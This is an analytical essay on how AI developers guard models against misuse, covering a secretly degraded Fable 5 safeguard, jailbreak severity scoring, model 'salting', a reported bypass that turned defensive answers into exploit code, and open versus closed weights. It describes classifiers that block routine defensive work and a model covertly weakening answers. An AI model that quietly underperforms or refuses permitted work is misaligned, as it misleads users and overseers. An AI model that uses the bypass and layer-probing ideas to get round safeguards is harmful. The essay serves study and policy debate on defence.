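Most of the anger was about the secrecy. Lambert thought Anthropic had the right to use visible filters for biology and hacking, and asked why it hadn't built one for AI research too. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and wrote that he could not trust it for work in his own field. He later praised Anthropic for reversing quickly but said this did not fully restore trust. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may not want others to build frontier models with Fable 5, but considers the concealment a serious mistake. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

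The policy may also damage trust in safeguards that had nothing to do with it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", Goldman reports. Outsiders must take a company's word for much of what its unpublished safeguards do, and they have less reason to believe the company after it has secretly weakened answers that could help its competitors.

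Critics also worried that academic researchers would no longer be able to benchmark the model, according to Understanding AI. A safeguard can affect test scores, as Anthropic's figures show. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, while Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Because the fallback is visible, Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had hit a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. If the fallback had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen a slightly weaker model without knowing why. Hiding a safeguard also matters for safety research, because people who study how fast AI could speed up its own development need to ask the kinds of questions that the hidden safeguard covered.

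Users also can't contest the mistakes of a safeguard they can't see. The reporter who asked about protein could see the error and publish it, and the same question soon got a normal answer. With an invisible safeguard, a chip designer wrongly suspected of building a frontier model would have got poor advice and probably blamed the model. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would have relied on its own count, without user complaints to correct it.

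### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic is open about other parts of its safeguards. It publishes its system prompts and does not consider tricking Claude into revealing them a cybersecurity risk. It has disclosed that Fable 5 uses a two-stage classifier for hacking, modelled on the one described earlier. It has also said that it weighted the classifier's training data towards long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

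Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four categories and publishes long lists of examples for each.

| Category | What the classifiers should do | Some published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block all of it | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems |
| High-risk dual use | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find |
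| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find |
| Benign use | Allow it | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to see how it works |

Attackers gain little from this list, since they could learn most of it by asking Fable 5 a few dozen questions. It is more useful to defenders, because a security team can see in advance that the model should help analyse malware but will refuse to carry out a test break-in, and plan to use another model for that. The team can also report a blocked debugging request as an error, because Anthropic has said such requests should go through.

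The boundary between high-risk and low-risk help with finding flaws depends on what other companies release. Once another widely available model can find a certain type of flaw, helping someone find that type moves from high-risk to low-risk.

The public version of Anthropic's 2025 report on its biological and chemical safeguards describes classifiers, offline monitoring, exemptions for vetted users and payments for reported jailbreaks, but leaves out "information that could enable threat actors". Attackers can still learn from it that someone may be reading the logs, which may deter them.

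One of the company's newer checks is invisible to users and does not make answers worse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a short instruction that the system adds after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment includes a priority score for human review. They publish the method, but the example instruction they give is only "for illustration". On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

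A 1% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a filter that spoiled answers. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful (an illustrative figure), the filter would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations in a million, along with 78 of the 100 harmful ones. When a flag leads only to a review, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, but the customer still gets the full answer. Leaving answers unchanged also lets testers measure the model's actual behavior and gives an attacker no immediate sign of having been noticed. However, any harmful answer reaches the attacker before the review.

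### Scoring a jailbreak by who knows it

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in early July 2026, has five levels, from informational (0) to critical (4), each several times more serious than the last. Anthropic adds up scores on four components:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
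- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

It makes sense to rate a secret jailbreak lower than a public one when deciding what to fix first. In its 2025 report, Anthropic considered public universal jailbreaks the most important threat in biology and chemistry because they can help people who could never have found one themselves.

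Capability gain and discoverability both depend on the state of the world as well as on the jailbreak. Over time, capability gain tends to fall while discoverability rises. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today it scores zero for capability gain because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Discoverability mostly rises because a secret technique can become public at any time but cannot become secret again.

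A low discoverability score is therefore a reason to respond to a jailbreak less urgently, but only while the jailbreak stays secret. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, which should reveal some leaks. This monitoring would be less likely to detect a state agency that found the same technique and kept it secret. The draft also lets Anthropic raise a calculated rating, for instance when a jailbreak has no near-term fix, but never lower it.

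Scoring confidential reports lower could also discourage people from making them, since keeping a jailbreak secret may lower the report's priority. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and his co-authors complain that companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, set their own repair schedules and don't guarantee to act at all (Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed its own rating system. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

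### What a refusal gives away

A safeguard can reveal part of its design by working. When Fable 5's classifiers fire, the app tells the user which model answered instead, and a business using the API gets a structured category giving the reason for the block. A refusal written by the model itself looks different from either. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, distinguishes API refusals from model refusals.

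An attacker who knows which safeguard blocked a request can concentrate on that one, while an attacker who sees only a general failure has to get past all of them at once. Similarly, a combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 30 tries.

Real safeguards are less independent than the dials of a lock, so hiding the layer probably helps less than this. But extra attempts also use up accounts if the provider closes those flagged too often.

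Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and this text can reveal still more. It may show how the model understood a request and what made it refuse. If a company hides or summarises the reasoning, honest users lose a way to check the model's work. Anthropic, in assessing whether Claude might undermine research at other companies, counts visible thinking text among the ways those companies' staff could notice harmful behaviour. Lambert suspects that developers could not fully stop models from revealing their reasoning without making them much less intelligent. He offers this as a hypothesis about why companies struggle to prevent rivals from copying their models.

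A company can remove some of the conflict between honest users' needs and security by telling users that a request was blocked without telling all of them why. A customer needs to know that a weaker model wrote the answer, but usually not which classifier fired or how close the request was to passing. The company could show every user the notice and give the details only to customers it has vetted, or to staff who handle appeals.

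### Secrets that change

Keeping a fixed design secret helps only until somebody works it out. Changing the design regularly, or varying it between customers, makes each discovery less useful to an attacker, much as changing keys does for a cipher.

Security engineers do something similar with passwords. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but an attacker could scramble millions of common passwords once and compare the results with any stolen database. To prevent this, a site adds a different random string, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it. The attacker then has to repeat the work for every user. A salt helps even if the attacker can read it, because it works by being different for each user.

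"Salting" a language model means giving each deployment slightly different weights, for example through a small amount of extra fine-tuning, so that a jailbreak developed against one copy is less likely to work on the others. Suppose there are *D* versions and a jailbreak found on one has a probability *p* of working on each of the rest. On average it works on

1 + *p*(*D* − 1)

of them. With 100 identical versions, *p* is 1 and a single jailbreak opens all 100. If variation reduces *p* to 0.1, it opens about 11. The attacker can know that the developer salts its models and still have to do most of the work again.

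Varying a safeguard between copies of a model helps only if it changes the weakness that an attack exploits. When DeepSeek replaced one model with another, a jailbreak that was already public worked unchanged on the new one. Small random differences between copies could easily fail to stop an attack in the same way. A company with 100 versions also has to test 100 versions, and an attacker with several accounts can look for the weakest. Customers may reasonably object if the same request works on one version and fails on another.

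Changing a safeguard over time avoids some of these problems. If a company replaces its classifier every 30 days and an attacker needs 20 days to find a jailbreak that the replacement stops, the jailbreak is useful for ten days, and if finding it takes 35 days, the jailbreak is never useful. Retraining Fable 5's biology classifier took several weeks, so a 30-day schedule would be hard to keep, but a company can change its written instructions and thresholds much faster.

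None of this works well with public weights. Even if every download were slightly different, an attacker would need only one.

### When hiding the design is worth it

A developer can find out how much a safeguard depends on secrecy by giving one group of skilled attackers its full design and another group only ordinary access. If the group with ordinary access needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak and the informed group needs 30, secrecy adds ten hours, and the safeguard would still take 30 hours to break if the design leaked. If the informed group needs one hour, nearly all the protection came from secrecy. The developer could publish the two times without revealing anything about the design.

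If a safeguard does well in such a test, it seems worthwhile to hide its thresholds, its training data and which layer blocked a request. These details are fairly easy to change after a leak, and honest customers don't need them as long as they know when a safeguard has affected their answer. An outside evaluator bound to confidentiality should still see them, because otherwise only the company can tell how strong the hidden safeguard is.

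Fable 5's invisible safeguard fails on these terms, largely by Anthropic's own account. The company hid the safeguard so that it could release the model before building one robust enough to be visible. It did not do this for biology or hacking, where it considered misuse most dangerous, and instead accepted many false positives. Within days, Anthropic began replacing the hidden safeguard with a visible one. Either the secrecy had saved less time than Anthropic thought, or the first visible version was less robust than the company had said it needed to be.

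## Who can find and repair a failed safeguard

A safeguard will eventually fail, whether it is hidden or published, and someone then has to notice the failure and correct it. Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders are better at both when they have the model itself. The argument comes from computer security, where people have tried both secrecy and openness for decades and now mostly prefer openness.

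### What computer security learned from publishing

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how the reporting of software flaws has changed. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, people who found flaws told one another through email lists and online magazines, and companies sometimes responded with legal threats. Both sides gradually moved towards coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the flaw. Many companies now pay for such reports through bug bounty programmes.

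Cryptographers invite attacks on a system before anyone relies on it. NIST chooses encryption methods through competitions of several rounds, and every entrant has to publish its full design. This review exposed a serious failure in SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that would withstand quantum computers. Researchers broke a related method and found that their attack also worked on SIKE.

People usually summarize the experience of open-source software with the programmer Eric Raymond's line that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so a company that hides one leaves its users exposed to the next person who finds it. Publishing the flaw pressures the company to act and shows other developers what to avoid.

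Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to making secrecy the main protection. They argue that this creates a false sense of security and that systems closed to outside criticism tend to be weaker.

Their longest example concerns anonymised data. Around the 2000s, organisations including AOL and Netflix published records of what their users did, with the names removed. Researchers showed that they could identify some of the people. Organisations became more careful about publishing data, and the field developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of reasoning about how much a published result can reveal about one person. But nobody could undo the original publication, as Hall and colleagues note in the longer version of their paper. The case supports public research into flaws, but it also shows the risk of releasing something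 that can't be withdrawn.

Hall and colleagues say that their subject is transparency in AI rather than the security of AI systems. They want developers to state clearly what their systems do not protect against, give researchers access, and agree on a process for reporting flaws that doesn't put the finder at legal risk. A company could do all of this while keeping its weights private.

They also point out that the comparison with security fails in places. For example, publishing the measures that a model's training optimises can make them easier to game, a problem with no good parallel in security. They see only "limited parallels" between misuse of AI and the debates over encrypted messaging, where security researchers overwhelmingly defended tools that criminals also use. They mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better model for AI than computer security, because flaws in AI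 are similarly hard to fix, and that governments would then have more of the responsibility.

Openness also doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's caveat that open-source code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

### Why a model is harder to mend than a program

In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues argued that the case for open-source software doesn't apply to language models. They considered the most favourable version of openness, in which the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, and found four differences from software.

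- **Reading:** Programmers write code so that other people can read it. Nobody can look at a model's weights and see what it will do, and the training data is too large to inspect closely. In theory, an attacker can even plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) that nobody can detect with full access to the weights.
- **Checking:** Anyone can rebuild an open-source program and compare the result, bit by bit, with the version they downloaded. Retraining a frontier model costs a fortune, and because training involves some randomness, the result would not match anyway. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights.
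- **Patching:** Most software patches change a few lines. The cheap ways of changing a model, such as fine-tuning and unlearning, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the problem. The dependable way is to retrain from scratch, and even a retrained model may produce something harmful that nobody anticipated.
- **Who gets hurt:** A flaw in a program usually harms whoever runs it, so that person wants the patch. A jailbreak may harm people who have never used the model, and the person running it has every reason to refuse the patch.

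A simple formula shows why the last two differences matter most. Suppose attackers find a flaw on day *A* and defenders find it on day *D*. The repair takes *r* days, and another *u* days pass before it reaches the copies that attackers can exploit. If the attackers get there before the repair does, they can use the flaw for

(*D* + *r* + *u*) − *A* days.

For an ordinary program with illustrative values of *A* = 60, *D* = 90, *r* = 14 and *u* = 30, a flaw stays useful to attackers for 74 days. If openness lets defenders find the flaw on day 45, this period falls to 29 days. If openness also lets attackers find it on day 30, the period is 59 days, which is still shorter than 74. This is roughly the "many eyes" argument for openness, and it is a good argument for software.

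An attacker who jailbreaks downloaded weights controls that copy and never installs the repair. This makes *u*, the delay before the repair is installed, infinite, however quickly the defenders find the flaw. On a closed service, *u* is close to zero because the developer changes the only copy anybody can reach.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that, for now, openness favours attackers. They add that finding a vulnerability depends mainly on how much computing power someone will use, and that an attacker who profits directly may be willing to use more than a volunteer reviewer. They also doubt that openness has helped software as much as people say. They cite research that found no significant difference in the number or severity of vulnerabilities between open and closed programs, and cases such as Heartbleed, a serious flaw that went unnoticed in public code for years.

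The point about patching also applies to closed models. Anthropic can't edit a flaw out of Claude's weights any more reliably than Moonshot can with Kimi's. But the developer of a closed model can usually leave the weights alone and change the classifiers and instructions around the model. So an open model is hard to repair mainly because its developer doesn't control the computers it runs on.

### What outsiders can still do with open weights

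A good part of the open-source argument still holds. Zingg and colleagues credit research on open-weight models with much of what is known about the vulnerabilities of language models, including closed ones. An outside researcher with the weights can study why a model refuses, test a defence that changes its internal states, or train it further and see what breaks. They don't need anyone's permission to do this, or an account that could be closed.

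Open weights also allow checks that a closed service can't match. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it itself knows that it is using the same model it tested. If the training data is public too, anyone can check whether it includes questions from a popular benchmark.

Some flaws are like software bugs. The table sorts four kinds of flaws by whom they harm, following Zingg and colleagues' distinctions.

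| Flaw | Who suffers | Repair on a closed service | Repair of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the scripts that load a model | Whoever runs it | The developer corrects its own software | Reviewers can read and correct the code, as with any program |
| Text on a web page that misleads an AI agent | The agent's user | The developer updates the service for every user | Users have good reason to install a fix, if they hear of it |
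| A backdoor in the weights | The model's users | The developer can replace the model, but customers must trust it to look | Anyone can look, probably without finding it, and a dependable repair means retraining |
| A jailbreak that yields help with an attack | People who may never use the model | The developer updates the service for everyone, attackers included | Honest users may install a fix, and attackers keep the old copy |

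Inspection by many people helps most with the first two rows of the table. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face that came with malicious code, and public scripts make such code easier to catch. The dispute about withholding weights is mainly about the last row, where openness helps least.

Withholding only the most dangerous models would harm safety research less if findings from weaker models carry over to them. Findings often do seem to carry over, since much of what researchers learned from open models later proved useful on closed ones. But defences can behave differently in larger models, and researchers have mostly tested tamper resistance on models several hundred times smaller than Kimi K3. A developer could lend a large model's weights to a few research groups under supervision. That would answer some questions about whether findings carry over, but the developer would still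 decide who could study the model.

### How Anthropic repaired Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to repair a safeguard on a closed model in public, despite having prepared more than usual. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days, against the wishes of some, so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

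Fable 5 came out on June 9. By June 12, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards without needing special access to its internals. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked the model for defensive work and turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic confirms that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

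Anthropic received the government's order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut both models off for everyone. The letter didn't describe the government's concern in detail, and at that point Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. This was very different from coordinated disclosure, the practice among security researchers, in which a developer gets a description of the flaw and some time to fix it before anyone acts publicly.

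Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had used such letters fairly often for chip exports to China, but never for anything this broad.

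Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

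The repair took at most 18 days, counting from the order to the end of the controls. Engineering probably took only part of that time, since Anthropic was also negotiating with the government and reviewing the report with Amazon. Anthropic could have trained the same classifier without taking Fable 5 offline, as it did later when it revised the biology classifier.

The 99% figure measures only how often the classifier stops the one technique that Amazon reported, and a determined attacker would try variations. Anthropic also says that researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

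### A repair that blocked very little

Anthropic argued throughout that the bypass hadn't unlocked anything dangerous. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found. All eight models it tried could write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and by then fairly old model.

Kimi K2.7 is the most informative example on the list because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, whereas OpenAI does not publish those of GPT-5.5. An attacker could have got the same help by running the model themselves, without anyone monitoring them.

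Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the result. Moussouris and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, both support its account. Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and said that what Amazon found didn't appear to be unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that Stamos organised against the order. The letter is weaker evidence on the technical question, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the report. The government may also have known something it didn't publish.

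If Anthropic is right that other models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same work, the repair did very little to stop attackers. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, so an attacker may still get roughly the same answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it.

Anthropic changed a safeguard for every user of Fable 5 at once, attackers included, which no developer of an open model could have done. But the episode didn't show how Anthropic would cope with a universal jailbreak that criminals were already using. Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June. For the worst cases, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

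### What the repair cost users and defenders

The suspension affected far more people than the bypass did. Anthropic said it was being forced to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Security executives at companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

Defenders outside the United States fared worst. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government relented on June 26 for a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. At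 the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

Some of the drawbacks continued after July 1. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but hasn't said by how much. Moussouris had predicted this. She argued that the behaviour in Amazon's report could not "meaningfully be fixed", because finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is the ordinary work of defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that this work now goes to a weaker model and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

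She overstates her case in places. A company can block a technique, as Anthropic did. Her company also sells help with managing vulnerabilities, so the change hurts some of her customers. But her main point is well supported. Anthropic itself calls what Amazon got from Fable 5 "routine defensive cybersecurity work", a borderline activity that its classifiers block out of caution. Blocking it more thoroughly stopped more legitimate work, with little apparent effect on attackers, who could use other models.

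Stamos was more worried that other companies might remove abilities defenders rely on if a government can take a model off the market for helping someone find a flaw. Anthropic made a similar complaint on June 12, saying that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

Central control over a model lets a developer withdraw it if it is dangerous, but it also lets a government force the developer to withdraw a useful model for reasons nobody outside the government can examine. Zingg and colleagues count protection against this among the benefits of open weights, and cite the Fable 5 order as an example of the risk. A security team running Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, on its own computers kept working through June.

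### When the old copies remain

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9 and Amazon's researchers had found the same bypass, Anthropic could have released a corrected version or a filter to run alongside the model, but neither would have reached everyone who had a copy.

Software companies can deliver fixes through app stores and automatic updates, but Zingg and colleagues point out that open models have nothing comparable. People who run a model offline may never hear about a new version. If they have fine-tuned the model, the new version may not fit their changes or may break their systems. A fix can still help honest users, especially against attacks aimed at them, and companies that host open models for others could adopt it quickly. If most people use an open model through a few hosts, those hosts could stop a fair number of careless attackers, though more careful ones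 would keep using the copy they downloaded before the fix.

A closed developer can release a model with some uncertainty about its safeguards and correct them as reports come in, which is roughly what Anthropic did. An open developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. For that reason, Zingg and colleagues argue that open developers must test a model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss followed this approach.

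Only the developer can repair a closed service, however, and it may not do so. DeepSeek could have blocked a published jailbreak on its own servers but left it working. When a developer neglects a safeguard, customers of a closed service can only complain, but users of an open model can add it themselves.

### What Z.ai could fix in two weeks

Z.ai combined closed and open release for GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks, during which the model was in effect closed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models.

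Z.ai writes in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests, although both have the same base model. An unexpected gain of this size is a good reason to let outsiders examine the model before a release that can't be reversed.

While Z.ai held the weights, it could do nearly everything a closed developer can. It could retrain the model to refuse more requests, and any correction would have reached every partner at once. It could also have postponed the release again, reduced the model's hacking ability as Moonshot later did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or decided not to publish the weights.

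The delay could also help people who never used the model. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Each flaw that maintainers repair before the weights come out leaves attackers one fewer to exploit with GLM-5.3. Repairing these flaws may have been the most valuable use of the two weeks, because the benefit doesn't depend on any safeguard in the model.

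Two weeks is short for either task, though. Anthropic, despite its resources, took up to 18 days to deal with a single bypass. Z.ai had 14 days to find and correct every important weakness, and its partners had the same 14 days to repair the software they depend on. Many organisations take longer than that to install an existing patch.

However long Z.ai had delayed the release, it could not have controlled what happened afterwards. If somebody discovers a weakness in the third month after release, Z.ai can correct it only in its next model. A temporary restriction is therefore better suited to getting the world's software patched than to perfecting the safeguards in a file that attackers will be able to edit.

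### Letting outsiders examine a closed model

The strongest remaining argument for open weights in this area is that they let outsiders examine a model independently. If only the developer can examine it, the public learns about its failures when the developer chooses to disclose them. Closed developers can give outsiders access in several ways without publishing the weights, but none provides everything that open weights would.

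Bug bounties are the most open way for outsiders to look for failed safeguards. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne. Anyone can take part, but participants see only what a customer sees, and the company decides which reports count. Hall and colleagues found that many AI companies' terms of service prohibited or discouraged the work needed to find flaws. Even a bounty programme's rules can contain such restrictions. Amazon's report suggests that ordinary access is enough to find a bypass, since its researchers found one that thousands of hours of invited testing had missed or not considered serious. Ordinary access is less suited to finding out why a safeguard failed or how many people have already exploited the failure, which would require the developer's logs.

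Government testers can get more access. Anthropic has promised designated US agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign technical staff to help the testers, tell the government about serious jailbreaks, and provide new safeguards for independent testing. Testers can then look for failures before release and check repairs afterwards, as CAISI did in June.

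But these agencies answer to the same government that can order a model off the market. They are also national bodies. Chatham House criticises restrictions on foreign access partly because they shut out the AI safety institutes of allied countries and so reduce the evidence available to everyone. AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but the June order barred foreign nationals from using the model.

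Zingg and colleagues suggest a third possibility, in which a closed developer shows its weights, data and training code to a government or an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The developer could also permit unannounced checks that the model it serves is the one it promised. The auditor could investigate most of what an outside researcher can in an open model, and could also see the classifiers and monitoring, which don't come with downloaded weights.

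Even a full audit of this kind can't establish that the training data shown to inspectors produced the weights in use, a problem Zingg and colleagues describe. Fewer people would also be looking. Zingg and colleagues warn that people tend to trust a model with an official stamp of approval, whether or not the inspection justified it.

How much the public gains from an inside evaluator depends on what the evaluator may publish. A confidentiality agreement has legitimate purposes, such as keeping an unrepaired jailbreak secret, but it can also hide an embarrassing result, and readers of the final report can't tell which happened. Hall and colleagues mention AI researchers whom developers told to redact parts of their findings. In the security industry, companies that hire outside auditors often commit in advance to publishing the report, which partly solves this problem.

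A similar commitment for AI could let a developer delay or remove the details of a working attack, but not the evaluator's overall judgement, the hours spent or the number of successful attacks. By that standard, the public learned rather little from CAISI's tests of Fable 5. Anthropic's post reports the agency's favourable verdict, but not what the agency's researchers tried, how long they spent or whether any attack succeeded.

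## How long withholding keeps a capability out of reach

A company can keep its own weights private, but it can't stop a competitor from building a similar model and publishing its weights. Withholding therefore only delays when anyone can use a dangerous capability unobserved. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the delay as preparation time for defenders who already have the best closed systems. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and how people use it.

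### The gap in months

Researchers usually measure the delay by taking an open model's score and asking when a closed model first reached it. If closed models first reach a score *x* on date *c*(*x*) and open models on date *o*(*x*), the gap is

*o*(*x*) − *c*(*x*).

CAISI made this comparison for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Overall, the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025. At hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a little over four months earlier, in February 2026.

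The models had not all taken the same tests, so CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method common in standardised exams, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. On CAISI's scale, a model with ability *a* has odds of

10^((*a* − *d*)/400)

of solving a task of difficulty *d*. An extra 400 points of ability makes the odds ten times better.

Developers' own figures can make the gap look smaller than it is. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that no model could have trained on it.

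On 70 short tasks that AISI used to test specific hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

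The open models were also cheaper to run. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts may prefer a cheaper model even if it fails more often.

Estimates from the autumn are similar. On an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, puts the gap at 4.4 months. It compares the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as open models can. Mozilla's figure for open models is a doubling every 3.9 months. If both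 rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few unusually good or bad releases could change that estimate a lot.

GLM-5.3's weights were released at the end of August. In September, CAISI estimated that the model's cyber gap was about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index and gives a longer gap for the same model. The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is dated December 3 and given in days.

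| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI in September, via AsiaOne | GLM-5.3, cyber | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
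| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon's Ergo, overall | 177 days |

The two figures for GLM-5.3 may conflict less than they appear to. In the October 23 issue of the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write that the best open model scores about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from late October leads to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and so does counting back four months from GLM-5.3's release. The gap is smallest on the day an open model comes out and grows until the next one does.

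### GLM-5.3 and the model Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but kept it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company was most worried by the model's ability to turn a flaw into the building blocks of an exploit (a working attack on that flaw) and then combine them into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Z.ai published a model with much the same ability less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

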